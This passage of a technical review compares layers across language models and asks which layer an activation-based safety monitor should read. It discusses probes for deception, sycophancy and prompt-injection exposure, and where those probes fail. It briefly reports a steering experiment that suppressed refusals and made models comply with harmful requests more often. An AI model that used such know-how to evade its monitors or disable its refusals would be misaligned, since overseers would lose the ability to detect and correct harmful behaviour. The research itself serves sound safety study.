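They don't derive that proportion, but a simple calculation makes it plausible. Suppose a model uses n layers for one job and m for the next, with errors of 4/n and 1/m. The total error is smallest when n is twice m. A 30-layer model should then split 20 to 10 and a 60-layer model 40 to 20, which puts the boundary at 0.67 in both. If a different training set made the two jobs equally hard, the boundary would be at 0.5 at every size. Boundaries would then stay at the same relative depth within a family but differ between families, provided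 that training finds something close to the best split. A job that needs a fixed number of layers would instead take up a smaller fraction of a deeper model.

Averaging also means that late layers can be useful even if each one changes little. Csordás and colleagues found that among 132 open models, deeper models score better on benchmarks even after accounting for width, although Hu and colleagues call the layers after the boundary "ineffective".

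Low scores on similarity measures are no proof of waste either. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use "effective depth" for a different quantity, a summary of how many distinguishable states the residual stream passes through. They prove that if all L layers add equally variable and completely unrelated updates, its value is

2L / (L + 1)

This value is 1.94 for 32 layers and 1.98 for 80. A model in which every layer writes something new would still seem to have fewer than two distinct states, because each state contains all the earlier additions. Fifteen of the sixteen models measured fell below this value, and the shortfall depended more on model family than on size. It was 40 to 41% in OLMo 2 and 23 to 28% in Pythia.

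### Looped models

In an ordinary transformer, the number of layers is also the number of steps in the computation. Looped models run the same block of layers several times, so they take more steps than they have layers. In ordinary models, how widely a layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens changes from stage to stage. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* measured this spread in four looped models to look for stages.

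Ouro was looped from the start of its training, and each pass through its block resembled a full pass through an ordinary Llama model. Each of Parcae's passes resembled the one pass of a control model trained without repeats. A Llama model converted to looping after its original training kept its first and last stages in separate layers outside the loop and repeated only the middle stages. The exception was Huginn, whose attention pattern matched no ordinary model in the comparison. The paper attributes this to Huginn normalising the residual stream itself at every layer.

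Relative depth therefore has to be measured within the block rather than over the whole computation. If a 24-layer block runs four times, a stage a quarter of the way through it occurs at steps 6, 30, 54 and 78 of 96, which are relative depths of 0.06, 0.31, 0.56 and 0.81 over the whole run. In Ouro, early layers in the later passes even convert the activation back out of a form that the output head can read, so the model partly undoes its prediction and forms it again.

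The stages can also drift if a looped model runs for more passes than it did in training. This happened in Ouro but not in the converted Llama. The paper reproduced the difference in small Parcae models trained with at most 16 passes and run for up to 128. The stages drifted when each pass carried over all of the previous residual stream, but stayed in place when each pass carried over only a quarter of it.

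Looped models also rely more on their late steps. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) compared looped models that run for 24 steps with an ordinary 24-layer model in *From Growing to Looping*. The looped models had higher depth scores, and their late steps changed the top five tokens more. Attention's contribution rose and fell every four layers, the length of the repeated block. A model grown by duplicating layers showed the same cycle, although its layers were free to diverge after each duplication. A single boundary near the middle would describe neither looped nor grown models well.

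### New residual connections

Some recent designs change the residual stream. Hyper-connections replace it with several parallel streams and learn how to mix them. Full attention residuals let each layer weight the outputs of all earlier layers and combine them. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ten designs at about 400 million parameters, making deeper models narrower. Going from 16 to 32 layers slightly raised the standard design's loss, from 2.759 to 2.782, but lowered the loss from 2.729 to 2.699 with hyper-connections and from 2.751 to 2.718 with full attention residuals.

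The new connections also made late layers depend more on one another. Wang and colleagues skipped layers in the last three quarters of 32-layer models and counted how often this changed a later layer's addition by more than 45%. This happened for about 1% of layer pairs in the standard design, 7% with hyper-connections and 16% with full attention residuals. So late layers in a deep transformer don't have to be nearly independent of one another, as they are in Llama 3.1.

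The logit lens gave a different curve for each design. The standard model approached its final prediction steadily. The model with hyper-connections stayed further from its final prediction in the earlier layers, and the one with full attention residuals approached its final prediction less steadily. A fixed threshold would probably place the boundary at different depths in these models, even though they have the same number of layers and the same training data. The comparison is imperfect because the two modified models have no single running sum to decode. For full attention residuals, the researchers decoded the mixture that the next layer would read.

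This matters for current models, since Wang and colleagues report that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 use related designs. But the results don't carry over directly, because more constrained versions of both connections lost much of the benefit of extra depth. In one of these versions, which groups layers into blocks, the first few layers keep reading the embedding and don't use the output of the layers just before them. This stretch covered 2 of 16 layers, 5 of 24 and 8 of 32, so its share of the layers doubled from 0.125 to 0.25. Starting from the 16-layer model, the same-index rule would put the end of the stretch at layer 2 of 32, the same-fraction rule at layer 4 and the same-distance rule at layer 18.

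## Which layers of two separately trained models correspond

Stage boundaries give only a few points at which to compare two models. Comparing every layer of one with every layer of the other gives hundreds, and it doesn't require deciding what any layer is for. Researchers compare how two layers arrange the same texts, or they train a map that translates one model's activations into the other's. They can't subtract one model's activations from the other's directly, because the coordinates are unrelated and the vectors often have different numbers of dimensions.

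### Counting shared neighbours

Wolfram and Schein compared arrangements with a measure called mutual nearest-neighbour similarity. Both models process the same n texts. For each text, the researcher finds the k other texts with the most similar activations at a layer of the first model, then does the same at a layer of the second. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two layers have in common:

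similarity = (neighbours in common, added up over all texts) / (k × n)

Suppose there are five texts and k is 2. At one layer, the nearest texts to A are B and C. At the other they are B and D, so the layers share one neighbour for A. If they share 2, 1, 2 and 0 neighbours for the other four texts, the total is 6 out of a possible 10, and the score is 0.6.

With so few texts, 0.6 is close to chance. Each text has only four possible neighbours, so picking two at random would give k/(n − 1), or 0.5. Wolfram and Schein set k to 10 and used 2,048 texts, which lowers chance to 0.005, so a score of 0.4 would be about 80 times chance. Scores from studies with different numbers of texts are therefore not comparable, and *A theory of platonic representations in language models* also criticises the measure for depending on sample size.

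Rotating a model's activations doesn't affect the score, so two layers can score highly without having any coordinates in common.

### Every layer against every other

Wolfram and Schein tested 24 open models from five developers, with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers. They ran the models on texts from OpenWebText, which consists mostly of news articles, and compared activations at the last token of each text. For each of the 276 pairs of models, they filled in a grid with a row for each layer of one model and a column for each layer of the other.

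In every pair of models, similarity was higher on average near the diagonal of the grid, where early layers are compared with early layers and late layers with late ones. Changing k, even to 1, did not remove the pattern. Middle layers matched their best counterparts about as well as early and late layers did, so the agreement wasn't limited to layers near the input or output.

Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so an ordinary significance test, which treats each cell of the grid as independent evidence, overstates significance. Wolfram and Schein therefore cut each grid into blocks of 5 × 5 cells and reassembled randomly chosen blocks 100,000 times, which keeps the resemblance between neighbours but removes any diagonal pattern. They counted how often a scrambled grid had as strong a diagonal as the real one. The largest p-value for any pair of models was 0.00484, or 0.0154 with 10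 × 10 blocks.

In four of these 276 pairs, the models were not trained separately, because one is the instruction-tuned version of the other. The result also holds for all the other pairs.

### A band wide enough for all three rules

The test shows that layers correspond in roughly the same order. Whether they correspond by relative depth depends on what counts as "near the diagonal", because a grid with 80 rows and 32 columns has no single diagonal. Wolfram and Schein use a band. If the shallower model has L layers and the deeper one has L′, the band for layer l of the shallower model runs from

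layer l to layer l + (L′ − L)

of the deeper one. The lower edge of this band is the same-index rule, and the upper edge is the same-distance rule. The same-fraction rule always falls between them. A high average within the band is therefore what all three rules predict, and the test can't choose among them.

For Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, each of Mistral's 32 layers has 80 − 32 + 1 = 49 partners in the band. That makes 32 × 49 = 1,568 of the 2,560 cells, or 61%. The same calculation for other pairs from the study shows how the band widens as the difference in depth grows:

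| Models | Layers | Cells in the band | Share of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | 32 and 32 | 32 of 1,024 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B | 42 and 32 | 352 of 1,344 | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B | 80 and 32 | 1,568 of 2,560 | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.2 1B | 80 and 16 | 1,040 of 1,280 | 81% |

The test is strictest when the two models have equal depth, but the three rules then make the same prediction. When the rules disagree most, nearly any orderly matching of layers would pass the test.

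The evidence for proportionality comes from plotting the best match for each layer. Wolfram and Schein report that these matches are never far from proportional. But between a 32-layer model and a 42-layer model, layer 16 would match layer 16 if layers corresponded by distance from the start, layer 21 if by relative depth, and layer 26 if by distance from the end. Those are relative depths of 0.38, 0.50 and 0.62 in the larger model, so the best matches could follow any of the three rules and still look roughly proportional.

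The paper's opening example pairs layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B with layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. This fits the same-distance rule exactly, whereas the same-fraction rule predicts layer 13. A second example pairs layer 30 with layer 40, which also fits the same-distance rule exactly, although the same-fraction rule's prediction is less than a layer away. Both examples are illustrations based on the neighbours of a single text, so they are weak evidence about which layers match best over all 2,048 texts.

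Comparing Llama 3.1 70B with Mistral 7B is more informative, because the rules' predictions differ by dozens of layers. The early layers of the two models match nearly one-to-one, which counts against the same-fraction rule in that part of the stack. If this match held up to layer 15, a relative depth of 0.47 in Mistral would correspond to 0.19 in Llama. The late layers of the two models are all fairly similar to one another, so the diagonal is weaker there and does little to distinguish between the rules. Only the middle layers are left to stretch over Llama's extra depth, as in the mixed case.

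### Different texts, different grids

The diagonal also depends on the text. It was generally present for film reviews, another kind of web text. When Wolfram and Schein gave one model English books and the other their German translations, similarity fell and the diagonal weakened. The middle layers were then more similar to one another than to early or late layers, as one would expect if the middle layers depend least on the language.

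The diagonal disappeared when the inputs were random strings of 100 letters, digits and punctuation marks. Early and late layers from different models all resembled one another, while the middle layers did not match across models. The early and late layers tended to group strings by their last few characters, so strings ending in "Uc" were close together. Two layers can therefore agree strongly because both depend on something superficial at the end of the text. In the opening example with layer 10, many of the neighbouring news texts also ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter.

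Matching layers in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B were very similar at all depths on web text, but the later layers were much less similar on prompts that test instruction following. Both versions have the same number of layers, so a difference in depth can't explain this. A layer map fitted on web text may therefore be least reliable in the late layers when a chat model is following instructions.

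### What counts as similar

Other measures can give different results for the same activations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks the distances between all pairs of texts in each model and correlates the two rankings. Distant pairs count as much as close ones, which makes RSA a global measure. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, developed a version that can give more weight to close pairs.

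The paper illustrates the difference between the local and global scores with 20 artificial points in five groups. If the groups move but keep their internal arrangement, the local score is 1.00 and the global score is 0.14. If the groups stay in place but the points within each group trade positions, the local score is −0.16 and the global score is 0.93.

Real models are closer to the second case. Wu and Khosla compared the second-to-last layers of pairs drawn from 16 language models and found global agreement of about 0.53 on web sentences. Agreement dropped to about 0.10 when they counted only sentence pairs in which one sentence was among the other's 50 nearest out of 10,000. Models largely agree about which sentences are far apart, but much less about the order of distances among similar ones. Two models can share a set of neighbours while ranking the distances within it differently,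 so this result is consistent with the high neighbour overlap that Wolfram and Schein found.

The choice of measure also affects whether a diagonal appears. Wolfram and Schein note that some earlier studies used measures that didn't reveal one. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) used another measure and found a diagonal between vision models, but between language models it found broad similarity across the grid, especially in their middle and deep layers. A measure that scores most layer pairs as similar can't locate a layer's counterpart precisely.

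### Shared meaning in the middle layers

To find where models represent meaning, one can compare texts that share little else. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, used translated sentences and a measure called information imbalance. For each of N texts, they find its nearest neighbour in one representation, X, and look up how that neighbour ranks by distance in another, Y:

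imbalance from X to Y = 2 / (N − 1) × average rank in Y

With 1,001 texts, an average rank of 50 gives a score of 0.1 and a random ordering gives about 1, so lower is better. Swapping X and Y can change the score, just as you can work out a number's square from the number but can't work out the number's sign from its square.

In DeepSeek-V3, activations for a sentence and its translation predicted each other best in the central layers. Prediction quality varied across layers in a similar way for English paired with each of six other languages. Averaging activations over many tokens gave better predictions than using the last token alone. The last-token activations that Wolfram and Schein compared may therefore miss part of the meaning that two models share.

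Acevedo and colleagues gave identical English text to DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B and compared layers at equal relative depth. Each model's activations predicted the other's well until roughly the midpoint, apart from a small discrepancy about a tenth of the way up. In the second half, DeepSeek-V3's activations predicted Llama's far better than Llama's predicted DeepSeek-V3's. A late layer in the smaller model may therefore correspond to a layer in the larger one that also captures distinctions the smaller model lacks, which a symmetric score would hide.

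Where these meaning-rich layers sit seems to depend on what a model learns to predict. Acevedo and colleagues compared activations for different photographs of the same kind of object in two vision transformers. Image-GPT, which predicts the next piece of an image much as a language model predicts the next token, had its best layer about 42% of the way up. DINOv2, whose final layer is meant to be used for other tasks, had its best layer at the end. Most of the language models discussed here are trained to predict the next token, which may be one reason their layers line up as well as they do.

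Studies that fix relative depth in advance disagree about where language models are most alike:

| Study | Measure | Layers compared | Where agreement is highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfram and Schein | Ten nearest neighbours | Best match for each layer | About equal at all depths |
| Acevedo and colleagues | Rank of the nearest neighbour | Same relative depth | The first layers, and from after 0.1 to about 0.5 |
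| Wu and Khosla | All distances | Same relative depth | Early layers, then declining overall |
| *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* | All distances | Same relative depth | The embedding, then the final layer |

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) compares five models on two sets of 160 prose inputs. The correlation between the models' distances was at least 0.90 at the embedding, which the paper attributes to words the inputs share. It was lowest a quarter of the way up, 0.33 to 0.45 in the middle, and about 0.64 at the final layer. Wu and Khosla also found that early agreement depends largely on vocabulary. Scrambling the words of a sentence in one model barely reduced its agreement with the other in the first layer, but reduced it a lot in deeper layers.

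The dip in the middle has two possible explanations. The models may represent the inputs differently there, or their matching layers may sit at different relative depths, so that the comparison pairs the wrong layers. Comparing layers only at equal relative depths can't distinguish between these explanations. Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other could, because in the second case a better match would appear between layers at different relative depths.

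### Predicting a deep model from a shallow one

Training a map between two models is a stricter test than comparing neighbours, because the map has to produce the target model's coordinates. Procrustes analysis allows only a rotation or reflection, so it is stricter than a general linear map, which can also stretch some directions and shrink others.

Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. That makes 1,344 maps. They scored each one by its relative error:

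error = length of (14B activation − predicted activation) / length of 14B activation

If the deeper model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, no layer of the shallower model should predict those layers well. Instead, layers at the same relative depth predicted each other best. Some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others, but the overall pattern suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computation over more layers.

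This is better evidence for the same-fraction rule than the band test, because the rules match layer 14 of the smaller model to widely separated layers of the larger one (14, 24 and 34). But it can't rule out the mixed case. With four fixed layers at each end, layer 14 would still match layer 24, and layer 8 would match layer 12 rather than layer 13.7. That difference would be hard to see on a plot where neighbouring layers give similar errors.

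The result also covers only one pair of models from the same family. Like the cosine-similarity boundary measurements on Qwen 2.5, it fits the same-fraction rule best, but both come from a family whose models may have shared much of their training.

### Learning the layer map

Sudakov and colleagues trained one system, MATCHA, to predict all the target model's layers from all the source model's layers at once, instead of training a separate map for each pair of layers. They built it to move tools such as probes between models, but it also produces a layer map that one can inspect.

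MATCHA works in two steps. For each layer t of the target model, it first mixes the source activations, giving source layer s the weight

weight(t, s) = softmax over s of (q_t · K h_s / √d)

Here h_s is the activation at source layer s, K is a learned matrix, q_t is a learned vector for target layer t, and d is the length of that vector. The weights for each target layer add up to 1. The second step translates the mixture into the target's coordinates, using the same function F for every layer:

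predicted activation at layer t = F(sum over s of weight(t, s) × h_s)

Training minimises the squared error of these predictions on about a thousand conversations. The weights depend on h_s, so the layer map can change from prompt to prompt.

Sudakov and colleagues trained a separate system for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Higher target layers generally drew on higher source layers, and much of the weight fell on source layers at a similar relative depth. But each target layer drew on a band of source layers, not just one.

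When the two models had different depths, the line also bulged around the middle of the network. Some stages stretching more than others would produce such a bulge. For pairs that included Gemma, the maps were less clear and the predictions were worse.

To test whether the learned map helps, Sudakov and colleagues replaced it with fixed rules and kept the rest of the method. They then checked how often the real activation closest to a prediction came from the same prompt. With 300 test prompts, random guessing would succeed about 0.3% of the time.

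| Source and target | Learned map | Same fraction | Same distance from the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar size | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.716 |
| Larger to smaller | 0.847 | 0.757 | 0.759 |
| Smaller to larger | 0.808 | 0.686 | Not tested |

The learned map is clearly better than both rules, but the two rules are nearly tied. A score like this can therefore be higher for a flexible map without showing which fixed rule is more accurate. The reverse check, which tests whether the prediction is the closest one to the real activation, favours the same-fraction rule somewhat more when mapping from a larger to a smaller model (0.918 against 0.874). The learned map's advantage was largest between different model families, so a fixed rule is probably a better approximation within a family.

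Mixing layers accounts for part of the gain. When Sudakov and colleagues limited each target layer to its highest-weighted source layer, performance fell on every retrieval measure. This test is somewhat unfair to single source layers, because the researchers apparently imposed the limit on maps trained to use a mixture. The same-fraction version in the table is a fairer test because it used a single source layer for each target layer throughout training, and it also did worse than the mixture.

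Letting the map vary with the prompt helped too. On a measure of how well predictions preserve each prompt's five nearest neighbours, the full method scored 0.42, compared with 0.37 and 0.34 for two versions with fixed layer maps. If the best map changes with the input, no fixed rule for matching layers can be exactly right. But a weight shows only that a source layer is useful for predicting a target layer. A later source layer can be useful because the residual stream still carries what an earlier layer computed, even if the later layer's own computation differs from the target layer's.

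### Why one study finds a match only at the top

The success of these maps seems to conflict with a result from Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, who conclude that linear compatibility between models exists only in the last one or two layers. They trained linear maps between Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, both instruction-tuned, at six depths. They then passed each translated activation straight to the target model's output head and let it answer 100 MMLU questions. These are the accuracies at five of those depths:

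| Qwen layer, Llama layer | Relative depth | Qwen to Llama | Llama to Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| 14, 16 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 21, 24 | 0.75 | 0% | 0% |
| 27, 31 | About 0.97 | 67% | 0% |
| 28, 32 | 1 | 70% | 58% |

The sixth test used the last layer's output after normalisation and gave the same accuracies as the last row. Scores of 0% are below the 25% expected from guessing because the translated activations produced fragments of rare words instead of any of the four letters.

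Going straight to the output head skips the remaining layers, as the logit lens does, and this can fail even with the target's own activations. If Llama's real activation at layer 8 also produces nonsense, then so would a perfect translation of Qwen's layer 7, and the nonsense wouldn't be evidence about whether the layers match. Gorbett and Jana don't report the result for the target's own middle layers, and without that control we can't distinguish a bad translation from an activation that isn't yet readable.

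The missing control probably matters less at three quarters of the depth. In Hu's logit-lens experiment on the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, about two thirds of top tokens were already fixed by that point, though the text was repetitive. We might therefore expect a good translation from Qwen's layer 21 to Llama's layer 24 to give at least some correct answers. The complete failure there suggests that the map loses something the output head needs.

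A map can lose that information and still have a low average error, because only a small part of the residual stream lies in directions that the output head uses, at least before the last layers. Suppose an activation is (10, 1) and the head uses only the second number. A prediction of (10, −1) has a relative error of 2/10.05, or about 0.2, but the number the head uses has the wrong sign. This prediction would score fairly well on Csordás and colleagues' error measure but fail Gorbett and Jana's test.

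Gorbett and Jana argue that the maps were not at fault, because the maps' fitting error was around 10⁻¹² at every depth. That figure more likely shows that the computer solved the regression equations accurately. It can hardly be the prediction error, because the training data had about 1.55 million pairs of tokens and each output coordinate of a map has only a few thousand adjustable weights, too few to fit real activations exactly. In another of Gorbett and Jana's experiments, which mapped final-layer activations from OLMo to Llama, the test loss levelled off at about 0.86.

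The last layers of two models may correspond partly because both models choose among nearly the same tokens, just as embeddings correspond because the inputs contain the same words. Across 23 pairs of larger models, the quality of text generated through a linear map correlated at 0.898 with how often the two models split text into the same tokens. Qwen and Llama agree on 92.5% of tokens and worked well together, while pairs that combine Gemma with another family agree on less than a quarter and failed.

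A better test of the middle layers would insert the translated activation at the matching layer of the target and let the remaining layers run. Sudakov and colleagues did something similar with steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. They translated a source model's activations into the target's coordinates, applied the target's vector for suppressing refusals, translated the resulting change back, and added it to the source model as it ran. This made the source model comply with harmful requests more often, and the learned layer map worked better than the fixed rules. So these maps preserve information that still affects behaviour after later layers process it. But they changed many layers at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the middle ones.

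## Which layer a monitor should read

Someone monitoring a single model doesn't need a map to another model, but still has to choose which layer to read. The usual method is to try every layer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) gives a full procedure for the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B.

To detect deception, they started with 306 true facts. Each fact appears twice, once after a system prompt saying that the assistant is honest and once after one saying that it is deceptive. The reply is the same both times: the fact with its last five words missing. They saved the activations on the reply and calculated, at every layer,

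direction = average deceptive activation − average honest activation

score = direction · h

A higher score means the activation h looks more like the deceptive examples. To validate each layer, they split the training examples into five parts, keeping both versions of each fact in the same part. They calculated the direction from four parts, measured AUROC on the fifth, and repeated this for each part. They then chose the earliest layer that reached the highest AUROC and tested the monitor on other datasets.

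This procedure selected layer 12, a relative depth of 0.38. But AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so choosing the latest of these layers would have given a relative depth of 0.63. On role-played scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, the best probe at layer 12 reached an AUROC of only 0.706. Validation finds the best layer for examples like those in the training set, but the lies told in deployment may be different.

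### Hallucination probes in seven models

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) found in *Detection Without Correction* that the best layer did not fall at about the same fraction of the stack in every model they tested, so the owner still needs to do this search. They gave seven models 500 trivia questions and trained probes to predict whether the answer would be wrong from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

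| Model | Layers | Best layer (% of depth) | AUROC before the answer | Highest AUROC over first five positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 9 | 0.619 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 45 | 0.481 | 0.583 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 0 | 0.631 | 0.668 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 47 | 0.663 | 0.726 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 59 | 0.658 | 0.705 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 25 | 0.603 | 0.660 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 85 | 0.630 | 0.671 |

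Layer count can't explain the scatter, because the two 12-layer models differ by 36 percentage points and the two 24-layer models by 47.

However, the probes are too weak to give much evidence about where the best layer is. In the five larger models, the model's own confidence in its answer detected errors better than any probe did. The sample is also small. Pythia-160M answered only about 48 of the 500 questions correctly, which gives its AUROC a standard error of about 0.04, and Qwen's is about 0.03. That is too much noise to distinguish layers whose AUROCs differ by 0.01 or 0.02. We would expect these results if the models had no common depth, but also if they had one and the probes couldn't detect it.

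The 0% for Pythia-410M is especially doubtful because it refers to the embedding, where the last token's vector depends only on which token it is. Roy and colleagues accept that an error in extracting the activations could have caused this result. A search can also select the embedding because word choice alone predicts the label. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) studies harmful instructions to robots, and its unrestricted search selected the input end of the network. The probe had an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00 there, but a classifier based only on which words occur did equally well. Setting a minimum depth keeps the search from selecting these early layers.

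### Larger samples from the Qwen family

The best layer to probe varies less with more training data. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) used 100,000 labels to train probes at every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models to predict whether a statement is true.

| Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth | Layers remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 16 | 0.67 | 8 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 18 | 0.64 | 10 |
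| 3B | 36 | 27 | 0.75 | 9 |
| 7B | 28 | 19 | 0.68 | 9 |
| 14B | 48 | 31 | 0.65 | 17 |
| 32B | 64 | 45 | 0.70 | 19 |
| 72B | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | 16 |

Extrapolated from the smallest model, the same-fraction rule predicts layers 32, 43 and 53 in the three largest models, and the same-distance rule predicts 40, 56 and 72. The measured layers are 31, 45 and 64. The first two are much closer to the same-fraction predictions, while the third falls between the two predictions.

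For probes that detect wrong answers in the newer Qwen3 models, however, *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes distance from the last layer as a steadier measure than relative depth. Just before the answer begins, the median best layer over several datasets was 19 of 28, 25 of 36 and 53 of 64. Extrapolating from the smallest model, the best layer in the largest would be 43 if relative depth stayed the same, and 55 if distance from the last layer did.

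The two properties may follow different rules because only one depends on the model's output. Whether an answer will be wrong depends on a prediction the model is still forming, and in Qwen 2.5 the boundaries found with the logit lens also stayed a few layers from the end. The truth of a statement already in the prompt is not tied to the last layers in this way. This explanation is tentative because the best layer for detecting wrong answers also changed with the questions. Its median relative depth was 0.58 on TriviaQA, 0.69 on GSM8K and 0.83 on MedQA, a set of medical questions. This spread is wider than the one between model sizes.

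Other models and properties give less regular results. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes to detect whether an AI agent had come across malicious instructions hidden in the material it was reading. The best layer to probe fell at different depths across eight models, and some models had a broad range of good layers while others had a narrow one. The paper therefore recommends searching for the best layer separately in each model.

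### Searched layers and copied ones

Published monitors read a wide range of depths, but a monitor's depth is evidence of a regularity only if the researchers searched across layers to find it. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, where they looked for conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B by cross-validation, although layer 30 did slightly better in a later run. Bajwa and Poesio report that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) also used probes to choose a layer for detecting strategic deception, and settled on layer 22 of the same model.

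Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for the layer by activation patching instead. They gave Llama 2 13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and patched in activations from the true statement that Toronto is. Patching at the end of the sentence changed the model's true-or-false answer up to about layer 15 of 40, so they read that layer. A probe can keep improving in later layers, after patching the same token has stopped working, which may partly explain why their relative depth is so much smaller than those for truth in Qwen2.5.

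Other researchers chose their layers in advance. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers read the layer halfway up the model and report no search for a better one. Their work informed monitors that Google has deployed. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) also mainly uses the middle layer, following earlier work. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses six layers at fixed fractions of the model's depth.

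*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 Anthropic study, compared layers for injecting concepts rather than reading them. It added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to a Claude model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 did best when the vector was added about two thirds of the way through the layers, but it still identified the concept only about 20% of the time. In another test, the researchers inserted a word into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Injecting the word's concept beforehand made the model more likely to say yes, especially when the injection was slightly above the middle layer.

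| Property | Study | Model | Relative depth | Searched or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of a statement | Marks and Tegmark | Llama 2 13B | 0.38 | Searched, by patching |
| Truth of a statement | *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* | Seven Qwen2.5 models | 0.64–0.80 | Searched |
| Strategic deception | Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.28 | Searched |
| Instructed deception | Bajwa and Poesio | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | Searched |
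| Sycophancy | Bajwa and Poesio | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | Searched |
| High stakes | Bajwa and Poesio | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | Searched |
| High stakes | McKenzie and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | Searched |
| Wrong answer | *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* | Three Qwen3 models | 0.68–0.89 | Searched |
| Wrong answer | Roy and colleagues | Seven models | 0–0.85 | Searched |
| Cyberattack request | Kramár and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | Fixed |
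| Lies | Al Zami and colleagues | Four models | 0.50 | Fixed |
| Lies and sabotage | Hollinsworth and colleagues | Several open models | Six layers, 0.30–0.90 | Fixed |
| Injected concept | *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 0.67 | Searched, by injection |

Only two monitors sit at a relative depth of 0.50, and the researchers fixed the layer for both in advance. Counting them as independent findings would make the results seem to agree on the midpoint, when the searches don't show that. Reading a middle layer is still a sensible convention. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that deception probes in Llama and Qwen models did no better than chance in early layers, peaked in the middle and then declined slightly. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) trained a detector for each of QwQ-32B's 64 layers and also found that the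 middle layers were consistently good.

The two high-stakes monitors are the closest to a controlled comparison because they share training data. Layer 20 of the 32-layer model would correspond to layer 20, 50 or 68 of the 80-layer model if matched by layer number, relative depth or distance from the last layer, respectively. The layer selected in the larger model was 31. But Bajwa and Poesio selected their layer by AUROC, McKenzie and colleagues selected theirs by accuracy, and the probes differed. Accuracy in the larger model also fell only slowly after its peak.

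### Input, intention and answer

In Llama 3.1 8B, deception (the model's intention) becomes readable at a relative depth of 0.38, before the stakes of a request (a property of the input) at 0.63. One might expect the input property to come first, then the intention, and finally the answer the model is about to give. The depths for wrong answers in Qwen3 fit the expectation that the answer comes last.

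Bajwa and Poesio suggest that complexity matters more. The stakes depend on a whole situation, and the probe typically reads 58 tokens to judge them, compared with six for deception. To recognise sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim, the model has to combine what the reply says with whether the claim is true. Marks and Tegmark likewise found that true and false statements separate at later layers when each statement joins two claims with "and". Their explanation is plausible, but the difference in depth matters little in practice, because layer 20, the best for high stakes, scores within 0.004 of the best layer for deception.

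It is also doubtful that the deception probe detects an intention to deceive. Its training examples differ only in the system prompt, so it may instead detect the system prompt's instruction after attention has carried it to the reply. The probe would then be monitoring the input, which could explain both its early depth and its poor score on role-played lies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues designed this kind of training pair, so the same doubt applies to their figure of 0.28.

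The best layer for reading a property can also differ from the best layer for changing it. When Bajwa and Poesio added their directions to the activations, they affected the model's own judgement of high stakes and sycophancy most at layers 6 to 10, but detection was best about ten layers later. The depths from Anthropic's injection experiments are therefore a poor guide to where a monitor should read.

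### What a wrong layer costs

A relative depth copied from one model to another can work well even if their processing stages sit at different relative depths, because accuracy often changes little between neighbouring layers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used equal relative depths in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. Averaged over three concepts, the AUROC at that depth was 0.957 in Qwen and 0.960 in Gemma, while the best layers reached 0.960 and 0.962 respectively. For the concept based on factual questions, every tested depth from three eighths upward came within 0.01 of the best in Llama and Qwen, and within 0.03 in Gemma. When nearly any layer in the upper part of the stack would work, success with a copied depth is weak evidence that the models' stages sit at the same relative depth.

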